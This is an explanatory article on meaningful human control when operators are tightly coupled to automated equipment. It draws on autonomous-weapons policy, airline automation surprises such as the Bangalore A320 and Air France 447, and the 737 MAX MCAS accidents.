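# Meaningful human control when the operator is tightly coupled to automated equipment

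## What is meaningful human control, and when is an operator tightly coupled to a machine?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, not only machines, determine what an automated system does and answer for the result. The phrase comes from the international debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars and hiring software. People disagree about exactly what it requires, and the question is harder to settle when the operator wears the machine, steers with it or looks through it.

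An infantry soldier on patrol at dusk might wear a helmet with a camera and a display. A program searches the camera's picture and draws a red box on the display around any figure that matches its pattern for an armed person. The soldier sees a box, raises a rifle and fires. The soldier pulled the trigger and could have held fire, but the box drew the soldier's eyes to that figure and marked it as a threat, perhaps in less than a second. It is therefore unclear whether the soldier judged the figure to be an enemy or simply acted on the program's classification. Pilots face a similar problem when an aircraft moves its own controls, as do people wearing powered suits that start a movement for them.

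### Where the phrase came from

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase in its title to a 2013 report on British policy by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. The phrase became a major theme in May 2014, when the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of weapon, held their first discussions of autonomous weapons. Many supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons proposed meaningful human control as a requirement for all weapons, because they expected that autonomous ones would not meet it.

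They worried mainly about accountability. If an autonomous weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong people, there may be no human who chose those targets, and so nobody who is accountable for the attack. Some critics added that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgment that a person should make, even if a machine could make it lawfully. There was also concern about safety, because a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets.

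Horowitz and Scharre found two views of what requiring meaningful human control adds to the existing laws of war. On one view, it adds no new rule but serves as a design principle that helps people use weapons lawfully. On the other, which they call maximalist, it is a separate rule, and a weapon that breaks no existing law would still be illegal if nobody meaningfully controlled it. In the case of the soldier at dusk, suppose the figure in the box really is an enemy fighter and the shot is lawful. Someone who holds the narrower view has little to object to, but a maximalist can still object that no person made the judgment.

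### The main definitions

Horowitz and Scharre propose three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the action is lawful. Third, the weapon is designed and tested, and the operators are trained, so that they can control it effectively.

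Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that fits the way armed forces already fight. Their example is a fighter pilot with only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, and computers then guide the missile. They count this as meaningful human control, which sets a fairly low bar for the moment of firing. Control in this example seems to depend largely on what engineers and instructors did years earlier.

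The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven went further in this direction in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action when it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. From this they derived two conditions:

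- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- Tracing: for any outcome, at least one person in the chain of design and operation understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A helmet program could fail the tracking condition while working exactly as its engineers intended. If it responds to body shape and the outline of a rifle, it would draw a box around a surrendering fighter as readily as an attacking one, although surrender is the fact that matters most to the law and to any decent commander. The tracing condition fails if the engineers never expected anyone to fire based on the box alone, but the soldier assumed they had tested it for that use. Neither condition requires anyone to operate a control or be present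 at the time. Having a person at the trigger therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful control in this sense, and a well-built system might, at least in principle, be under such control without one.

Tracking and tracing are hard to build from, as engineers cannot easily test whether a system responds to moral reasons. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control*, tried to close that gap with four properties that a design team could check:

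1. The team has set out explicitly the morally loaded situations in which the system may operate, and the system stays within them.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of each other, the task and the setting.
3. People bear responsibility only in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

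The third property applies most directly to operators who are tightly coupled to their machines. It rules out arrangements that blame a soldier or pilot for an action the equipment gave them no real chance to refuse.

### The American wording and the state of the rules

The United States uses a different formula. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for instance because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the system's. The interface must also give them transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need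 the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this text nor its 2012 predecessor makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. The vagueness is deliberate. A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every case. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reads the standard as a calculation of risk that depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. That is a reasonable defence of flexibility, but it gives operators and investigators no benchmark for judging whether the level was appropriate in a particular case.

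On a plain reading, the directive, which is the best-known official standard for human judgment, may not cover the soldier at dusk, even though software shapes the decision to kill. It excludes unguided munitions and systems that are not weapon systems. A rifle bullet is unguided, and a helmet display that only marks figures is arguably not a weapon.

No treaty is about to settle the matter. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that showed broad support for controls on AI weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant CCW committee had just proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. Midway through the CCW's review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its own tally of support, *98 States support a legally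 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference nevertheless ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), whose writer favours a treaty, Russia refused the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status, and the consensus rule lets any one of them block it.

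The United States is developing its own policy. In July 2026 the Pentagon was reviewing Directive 3000.09, within what Tan describes as a 90-day window for updating it. A month earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft that would write the "appropriate levels" formula into law and make it more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require weapons to allow for supervision, intervention and termination, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Pentagon is forming a new command to do so. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Pentagon had set deadlines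 for the command, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Much of the public argument uses simpler terms. A person is in the loop when the machine attacks only targets that a person has selected. A person is on the loop when the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while someone supervises and can step in. People are out of the loop when the machine does this with nobody supervising. Tan matches the first two terms to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised autonomous weapons, respectively.

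The border between them is less firm than it sounds. Tan describes a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. A human selected the formation, so a human is in the loop. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm now searches the area for single tanks supposedly from the formation, it is doubtful that the original human choice still covers them, because that judgment is out of date even though the hardware has not changed.

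Psychologists who study automation use "out of the loop" in a sense that is easy to confuse with the military one. In an influential 1995 paper, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used it to describe a person who has left the work to automation, has lost track of what is going on and is slow to take over. An operator who formally has a role in the loop can therefore still be out of the loop in this sense.

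A soldier can press an approval button without exercising judgment. Suppose the helmet display won't pass a target on until the soldier presses "confirm". The press proves that a person permitted the next step, and it will look like a human decision in the log. But the soldier may have had only two seconds and no information except the box around the target. If the previous hundred boxes were all right, pressing has become a habit. In Horowitz and Scharre's terms, the decision would be conscious but hardly informed.

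Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking the evidence behind it, makes this worse. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term in the 1990s, distinguished two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, such as a box around a farmer. Missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as an armed man whom the program failed to box, is an error of omission. Experimenters have looked for both using displays that mark targets. A confirm button guards, at best, against errors of commission, because the operator has nothing to confirm when no box appears.

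### What makes coupling tight

Inga, Ruess and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine Symbiosis*, give the clearest account of close coupling between operator and machine, but only for physical contact. They write that when the contact is tight and ongoing, the person's behaviour and the machine's depend on each other. Their main example is the exoskeleton, a powered frame that the user wears. The wearer and the frame both contribute effort to the same movement and must jointly determine where the limb goes.

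Engineers model tight coupling as one feedback loop with two controllers. The person and the machine each sense the surroundings and compare them with a goal, such as a position for the arm. Each then applies force to reduce the difference and senses the force the other applies. Most models assume that the two goals are identical. When they differ, the forces oppose each other and the person feels resistance. These models usually leave out the higher level of decision that sets the goals. That omission matters for meaningful human control because the higher level includes judgment about whether to move at all.

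An operator and a machine can share more than force. A headset shares the soldier's field of view, and here too each influences the other. When a box appears in the headset, the soldier's eyes and head move in response, which moves the camera, and the new picture determines which boxes appear next. Operator and machine can also share control over timing, as when a rifle sight holds the shot after the soldier has pulled the trigger and releases it when the aim is right. Operator and machine are therefore tightly coupled when they share a body, a control or a field of view, so that each acts on the other within seconds or less.

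Tight coupling is usually contrasted with supervision from a console. A controller who watches a fleet of drones on a screen is remote from the process, and no machine pushes against the controller's hand. The controller often has time to look away from the screen, question a colleague or call up another camera before sending a command. The difference is one of degree, though. The crew at an air-defence console may have seconds to stop an interception, so they have the time pressure of tight coupling without the physical contact. Directive 3000.09 waives the senior review for supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the targets are objects and not people. There are good military reasons for the waiver, as no human could pick out each incoming missile by hand, but it makes the review lighter for a class of weapons whose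 operators have very little time.

### Two rival expectations

Some expect close coupling to keep operators engaged. A driver who feels the steering wheel resist learns what the automation is doing without reading a screen, and someone who is always moving with a machine has little chance to let their attention drift, unlike a supervisor at a console. Inga and colleagues hold that a well-matched human and machine could recognise each other's intentions and achieve more together than they could separately. This is an ideal that they do not test in an experiment. They also concede that early machines of this kind are often unintuitive, so the weaknesses of both partners limit the result.

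The rival expectation is that tight coupling makes the machine's contribution harder to judge. To judge advice, a person has to separate it from the evidence and compare the two. This is easy with a message on a screen, but harder with a box that is already part of the scene when the soldier first looks at it, or with a push that has already begun to move the leg. The machine's contribution is then part of what the person sees or does, and the person may never recognize it as a suggestion.

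Good joint performance cannot show which of these two views is right, because a soldier and a headset may together hit more of the right targets than either would alone even if the soldier makes no judgments. Inga and colleagues report a growing body of work which holds that the best systems let roles shift between partners, with neither in superior control. This may be sound engineering advice, but it is hard to reconcile with any definition that requires people to stay in charge. Inga and colleagues respond that the human should always be able to switch the machine off completely, but this is a real safeguard only if the human notices in time that there is a reason to do so.

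### Four conditions

The definitions above combine what the operator can do in the moment with what designers, trainers and commanders did beforehand. Tight coupling makes the operator's part harder, so this reference uses a working test of four conditions that cover only that part. The test has no legal standing. It applies to one action at a time, especially to machine-initiated actions, which the equipment starts without a specific human command at that moment.

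1. The operator notices the machine's action. An informed, conscious decision is impossible without this, and it is the purpose of the directive's rule on feedback. It also follows from the demand of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues for compatible representations, since a pilot who does not know that the autopilot has changed its behaviour has the wrong picture of the aircraft.
2. The operator has time to weigh it. The fighter pilot shows that seconds can be enough when the question is narrow and training has prepared the answer. A fraction of a second allows a reflex, and a reflex is not a judgment about whether a figure is surrendering.
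3. The operator has evidence independent of the machine. This develops the requirement of sufficient information: someone whose only evidence for a box is the box can agree with it but cannot check it.
4. The operator can stop or reverse the action. Such an act is an override. It has to work physically, against the force or speed of the equipment, and the operator needs the authority to use it. Otherwise responsibility exceeds the ability to control.

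The third condition requires only that the evidence be independent of the particular system whose action is in question. A second radar, a radio call from a ground controller or a briefing on which aircraft are in the area would all count. This condition is the most contestable because a stricter reading, which excluded everything learned through machines, would rule out the pilot whom Horowitz and Scharre accept, since all of that pilot's information comes through machines. But a pilot who has no independent evidence and fires because one processor has labelled one dot as hostile is in much the same position as the soldier with the box, and it is fair to doubt that the judgment is the pilot's own.

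Official rules cover the four unevenly. The interface rules in Directive 3000.09 address noticing and switching off, and the Senate draft adds monitoring data and a means of termination. Neither requires a minimum time for the operator or a second source of evidence. Close coupling seems most likely to limit these two, because its appeal is speed and a single merged view.

When an operator fails the test, the machine may still be under human control. A commander who chose the place, the hour and the rules of engagement may have exercised control already, and some writers prefer to speak of "meaningful human command" for that reason. The test can show whether the person at the trigger adds a judgment of their own. For the soldier at dusk, that depends on whether there is enough light to see the figure's hands without the display, and whether the patrol can wait three seconds.

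## Why are pilots surprised by their own autopilots?

Airline pilots regularly find that the autopilot is doing something they did not expect. Researchers call this an automation surprise and trace most cases to a lack of mode awareness, meaning that the pilot does not know which of its possible behaviours the automation is carrying out now or which comes next. This happens even though pilots should be as well placed as any operators to notice the machine's actions, which is the first of the four conditions. They have worked inside automated systems for much longer than soldiers with helmet displays, and they train for it. They often have minutes to think, where the soldier at dusk has a second, and their instruments show what the automation is doing.

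### An autopilot is a set of modes

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the classic account of how this works, based on the Boeing 737-300. The core of the automation is the flight management system, a set of computers that can fly most of a journey. Pilots can use a panel of knobs and buttons to dial in a heading, altitude or speed and select the mode that will achieve it. They can also use a keyboard unit to type in a whole route, with heights and speeds along the way, which the computer follows without further input.

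A mode is a rule about which controls the automation moves, and towards which target. During a descent, the autopilot regulates the aircraft's speed and path, mainly with engine thrust and the pitch of the nose. In some modes the nose holds the path while the engines hold the speed. In others the engines idle and the nose holds the speed, so the path is whatever results. Either way, the pilot sees an aircraft descending on autopilot. The 737-300 had at least five ways just to change altitude. Short codes on the pilot's flight display show which modes are active.

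Pilots select modes, but the automation also initiates mode changes itself. It switches from climbing to levelling off when the aircraft nears its target altitude, and it changes mode to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot commands a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the 737-300 drops the commanded rate of climb and switches to a mode that protects the speed. The aircraft may then climb at a very different rate without any further input from the pilot.

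Computer scientists knew about mode errors long before this. A mode error happens when someone does the right thing for one mode while the device is in another, like typing text into a program that is waiting for commands. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet a minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost the same. At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, an angle of 2.5 degrees is roughly 600 feet a minute, so a pilot who mixed them up could descend about four times as fast as intended.

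A mode error in a word processor does no harm until the user types something, but an autopilot keeps flying the aircraft without further input, so a pilot who has lost track of its mode can also go wrong by doing nothing.

### A descent mode that the pilot did not select

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. Sarter and Woods use the accident to show how an indirect mode change works. The mode in question, open descent, sets the engines to idle, holds the speed with the nose and ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. A pilot could select it deliberately, by dialling in a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob. On their account, the crew at Bangalore got there another way:

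1. The pilot dialled in a lower altitude.
2. The aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered before, so the autopilot had already begun to level off. During that phase the software treated a new, lower altitude as an instruction to descend, and it engaged open descent without a pull on the knob.
3. The code on the flight display changed to show the new mode. The pilot had not asked for one and so had no particular reason to look.
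4. The engines went to idle. Without thrust, the autopilot could hold the selected speed only by lowering the nose, and the aircraft sank much too fast.

The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods infer what the pilot knew and looked at, which nobody can check now. The design is easier to judge. The same turn of a knob could have either of two effects, depending on how close the aircraft was to a number entered earlier, so this could happen without any part of the automation failing.

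Pilots find this kind of logic hard even when they have time to think about it. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain puzzling events in writing and received 178 usable questionnaires. In one scenario, an aircraft is starting to level off when the controller assigns a lower altitude. The pilot sets the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off. This happens because the autopilot has entered its altitude-capture mode and no longer responds to the new setting, which is nearly the reverse of what happened at Bangalore. Of the 89 pilots who got this scenario, 49 percent gave only acceptable explanations and 42 percent gave no acceptable explanation.

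Across five scenarios, the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable ranged from 83 percent, for a turn that a human pilot would also have overshot, to 21 percent, for a descent whose calculation pilots cannot see. The captains averaged nearly 11,000 flying hours and the first officers about 2,400, but neither rank nor hours predicted how well a pilot did. Pilots seem able to fly with these systems for decades without learning how they work, presumably because the systems seldom show the reasons for what they do.

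### The surveys and simulator studies

Sarter and Woods began by sending a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, asking for their own stories. They got 135 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. About 45 percent of the respondents agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had a story to tell are probably over-represented, so this figure is a poor guide to how common the problem was. The stories themselves are more useful. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, and 38 concerned the logic the computer uses to plan a climb or descent.

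In one of these, air traffic control had told the crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They complied but didn't update the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

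Sarter also sat in on 15 simulator sessions with ten crews converting to the 737-300. They picked up the standard procedures quickly. Late in the course, though, many could follow a procedure but not explain why it worked, and they struggled as soon as a situation departed from it.

The researchers then built a flight to test those weak points. Twenty airline pilots, 14 of them with experience on the type and six finishing their conversion, each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. An instructor played the other pilot and the controller. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with routine jobs such as changing the route, but unusual events went much worse:

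- Asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 pilots described a procedure that left the autothrottle engaged. Below 64 knots it would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot had pulled them back. Only four said at once that they would disconnect it, and one of those could not say why.
- Three pilots knew all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, which a crew might need to do in a hurry to avoid another aircraft. Seven knew none.
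- When the signal that guides the descent failed, its indication vanished from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display.

The first two items are answers to questions. A pilot who forgot to mention the autothrottle might still have held the throttles back by hand, as some said in the debriefing. The missing signal is stronger evidence because it happened in the simulated flight and the pilots had to notice it for themselves. The pilots also did not know the limits of their knowledge, and one of them said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

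The A320's automation was more autonomous than the 737-300's, so the two researchers collected A320 pilots' accounts of surprises and then ran a full-mission A320 simulation. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. The newer aircraft seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable, which is a worrying trend for anyone who relies on an override.

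### Crews notice the aircraft before they notice the display

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on their own studies, incident reports and accident investigations. They concluded that crews generally discover they have misunderstood the automation from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays that show the automation's state. In most cases the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have started down or through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

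In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 pilots fly simulated approaches. During one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode, which made the aircraft descend too fast and drop below the intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the rapid descent until the aircraft was well off the path.

A mode display can therefore satisfy a rule that the interface must show the system's status, yet still fail to inform the pilot in time. In terms of the four conditions, late noticing also uses up the time for judgment. A crew that discovers a wrong mode at cruising height, because the aircraft has not started its descent, has lost some fuel, but a crew that discovers it from how fast the ground is approaching may have ten seconds to respond.

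Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilot's understanding of it has gaps, and the feedback is weak. Pilots seem to know that the feedback is weak. The researchers heard one remark that, in paraphrase, was: "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." But nobody can stare at a mode display during busy phases such as the approach, when the modes change most often. The human-factors researcher Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for automation that helps pilots most when they have little to do and demands the most of them when they are busy.

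### Complacent pilots or poor coordination?

Researchers have long argued over whose failure this is. One side looks for the cause in the pilot's thinking. According to Ranaudo's *Startled* (2019), Endsley attributes 88 percent of accidents involving pilot error to problems with situation awareness, which she treats as a skill that people can train. In a related model that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010, automation that nearly always works makes people complacent, so they pay it less attention and lose track of what it is doing.

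Woods and Sarter describe these surprises as a breakdown in coordination between crew and machine, rather than choosing between "human error" and "over-automation" as the cause. In 2016, Amy Rankin and colleagues developed this idea into a model of sensemaking, in which pilots fit what they see into their current understanding of the situation and are surprised when something no longer fits. On this view, a pilot may be paying full attention and still be wrong, because the aircraft gives too little information to build a correct picture.

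De Boer and Dekker (2017) tried to settle the matter with a survey in *Models of Automation Surprise*. They asked pilots in the Netherlands about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Of the 200 who answered, 180 described an event. De Boer and Dekker compared the replies with three predictions they drew from the two models.

| | If complacency is the cause | If sensemaking is the cause | What pilots reported |
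|---|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards | It drops considerably | It need not drop | 59 percent reported no change; 9 percent a marked drop |
| Who notices | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot in 89 percent of cases, an alarm in 7, a colleague in 5 |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor situation awareness | Poor knowledge of the system | "System malfunction" in 63 percent, wrong input in 24, lack of knowledge in 19 |

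They concluded that the sensemaking model fits on all three counts. It is a useful survey, but it cannot carry that much weight.

Complacent pilots are unlikely to report their own complacency, and pilots who never noticed a surprise could not describe one. The survey had no question about how long the mismatch had lasted, so the 89 percent who noticed it themselves may have been slow to do so. The third row depends on De Boer and Dekker's reading of "system malfunction" as "the pilot misunderstood the system". They reason that certified aircraft systems seldom break. Their reading is plausible, but they did not check it against the events.

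The paper's percentages also don't all use the same base. Pilots named too much trust in 38 cases, which the paper gives as 12 percent, a share of the 315 causes they listed. The 63 percent must be a share of the 180 events, and on that base too much trust comes to 21 percent. If the 19 percent for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than their own lack of knowledge.

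The other studies give better support for the coordination view. In the study by Mauro and colleagues, many pilots could not explain the event at all, even when they were given the facts, which suggests that inattention is not the main problem. The two accounts are also less opposed than their supporters suggest. Weak feedback gives pilots little reason to keep checking a display, and pilots who seldom check it get few chances to correct a mistaken idea of how the system works.

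SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, raises two possible responses to the crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. One is to train pilots better in the modes of the autothrottle, and the other is to ask whether the automation has become too complex for a busy crew to understand and use with confidence. Woods and Sarter report that training departments had already run short of time, so they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job.

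### Air France 447

Unlike at Bangalore, where the automation kept flying in the wrong mode, the automation on Air France Flight 447 stopped flying the aircraft. The Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft lost all three sources of airspeed information, the flight controls dropped into a degraded mode, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. He began to climb, stalled the aircraft without realising it, and kept making the wrong inputs until the aircraft hit the sea. All 228 people on board died.

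In the passages that Ranaudo quotes from its 2012 final report, the French investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the crew probably never understood that they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed data. In the minute after the autopilot disconnected, the pilots could not work out what was wrong and stopped working as a team. Each problem made the other worse, until they no longer understood what was happening at all. The BEA attributed the pilot's excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock at the disconnection. It also listed the design of the warnings and the way airlines trained pilots for stalls among the causes.

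When the autopilot disengaged, this crew had what advocates of human control usually ask for, a human at the controls. But the pilots did not understand the aircraft's state, and they had to work it out within a minute or so from instruments that had just become unreliable. A Breaking Defense article on the accident observes that the automation worked exactly as its designers intended. It quotes Paul Scharre, who thinks it unreasonable to expect people to "do nothing 99 percent of the time, and then leap in".

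Airlines make it harder for pilots to take over from the automation. At a meeting reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to rescue any malfunction by hand flying, yet normally requires them to use the automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. The problem is inherent in traded control, in which either the person or the automation flies, because the automation tends to disengage when conditions are abnormal. The pilot then has to take over when the aircraft is hardest to fly.

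Training can help pilots handle surprises. Ranaudo describes a study in which researchers at Delft University of Technology divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten and had them practise failures in a simulator. One group knew which failure was coming and practised each kind in succession. The other knew only that something would go wrong, and the failures varied from run to run. Both groups then faced the same new emergency, with failing engine power and a weakened rudder. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed successfully, compared with two of the ten in the other group.

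The two groups called out the failures about equally fast, so the better-trained pilots did better because they made better use of what they noticed. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 20 pilots, and it tested mechanical failures rather than a confusing autopilot mode. Still, the result suggests that noticing a machine's action and having time to respond may not be enough unless the operator has practised working out what an unfamiliar event means.

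### Automation has also made flying safer

Ranaudo cites International Civil Aviation Organization figures showing that airliner accident rates have kept falling since manufacturers introduced highly automated aircraft in the 1980s. Automation navigates more precisely than people do and does not get tired. It isn't the only cause of the decline, because engines, weather forecasting and training improved over the same decades, but nobody has a serious case for returning to hand flying on transatlantic flights.

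Most surprises are also harmless. In the survey that De Boer and Dekker analysed, pilots had about three a year each. In 90 percent of cases the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one event led to damage. One pilot programmed a new approach while already flying one, and the aircraft could have turned back towards its starting point. The pilot understood why and was surprised for "a fraction of a second".

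Woods and Sarter argue that frequent breakdowns in coordination cause few accidents because pilots catch the problem in time and airlines develop workarounds, such as restricting the use of awkward features. If they are right, part of the safety that people credit to automation comes from crews who compensate for it. Accident totals don't measure the size of that part because they leave out flights on which a pilot stepped in and no accident followed.

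A good average also tells us little about the rare flight on which the automation is both wrong and powerful. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, describes "literal-minded" automation, which responds correctly to the situation represented in its data when the aircraft is actually in a different one. Dekker and Woods think the risk is growing as organisations give such systems more authority. Their main case is the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which software acting on readings from a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

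## What can a pilot do when the aircraft moves its own controls?

A pilot can pull against the movement, reverse it, or switch off the system that causes it. All three were possible on the two 737 MAX flights that crashed, but the crews still lost control to the software, and 346 people died. The F-16 fighter also has a system that takes over the controls without a command. It acts far more violently, sometimes while the pilot is unconscious, but it has saved at least a dozen pilots. Comparing the two systems helps identify which features of an automatic action take control away from the pilot.

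### How MCAS worked

The software on the 737 MAX was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing added it because of the aircraft's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s. In some conditions, the engines and their housings pushed the nose further up when it was already high, and MCAS was meant to push it back down.

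MCAS moved the stabilizer, a small wing at the tail that tilts as a whole. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer with switches on the control wheel, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. The stabilizer's scale runs from 0 units (fully nose-down) to 17 (fully nose-up), with neutral at 4.

MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. A high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, triggered it because this angle rises before a stall. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, and a high reading from either one was enough. MCAS then moved the stabilizer towards nose-down for up to about ten seconds, reducing the trim setting by roughly 2.5 units.

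Pilots could stop or reverse this with their trim switches. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switch. A brief correction could therefore lead to another full movement, and the software did not limit the number of repetitions.

Crews knew none of this before the first accident. Indonesian investigators quoted in The Phnom Penh Post found that neither the flight manual nor pilot training included any information about MCAS.

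### Lion Air Flight 610

Lion Air 610 left Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, follows the flight almost second by second. The miscalibrated left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. As the nose wheel lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an approaching stall, and it shook for most of the flight. The captain's speed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's.

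At 23:21:28 the first officer asked the controller what altitude the radar display showed. It was sensible to look for independent evidence, but the answer did little to establish the aircraft's altitude. The controller's figure was 900 feet, while the two pilots' displays showed 790 and 1,040 feet. A controller's altitude reading also normally comes from the aircraft's own transponder, so it was probably not independent.

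The flaps finished retracting at 23:22:33. MCAS immediately moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8, and the aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, although nothing suggests that the crew knew this. Just over two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps again, with no discussion on the cockpit voice recorder, and MCAS restarted in the second they finished retracting. A crew that knew MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted could have left them extended.

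KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations over the next five minutes. The captain countered each one by trimming back up, which kept the stabilizer at workable settings. Meanwhile the first officer was answering the controllers and reading out the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which had taken him more than a minute to find.

At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, and the timeline shows no exchange between them about the trimming. From 23:31:00 the automatic trim ran nose-down for a total of 23 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for only ten. Within 50 seconds the stabilizer had moved from 5.4 units to 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

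The captain's corrections all worked within seconds, which may have contributed to the trouble by giving him little reason to look for a more drastic remedy. He could have used a pair of cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. After several activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and their captain set the switches to cutout. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again and flew on to Jakarta using manual trim.

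That captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. According to the Indonesian investigation's contributing factors, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the aircraft's log mentioned neither the continuous column shaking nor the checklist that had solved the problem. The next crew therefore started without knowing what had worked.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

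Pilots knew more by the time of the second accident. On 7 November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the 737 MAX flight manual, warning pilots that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim and instructing them to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Investigators disagree about how well this information reached crews. Ethiopian investigators criticised a lack of documentation on MCAS, but the NTSB called that finding misleading because Boeing had sent the information to every 737 MAX operator four months before the crash.

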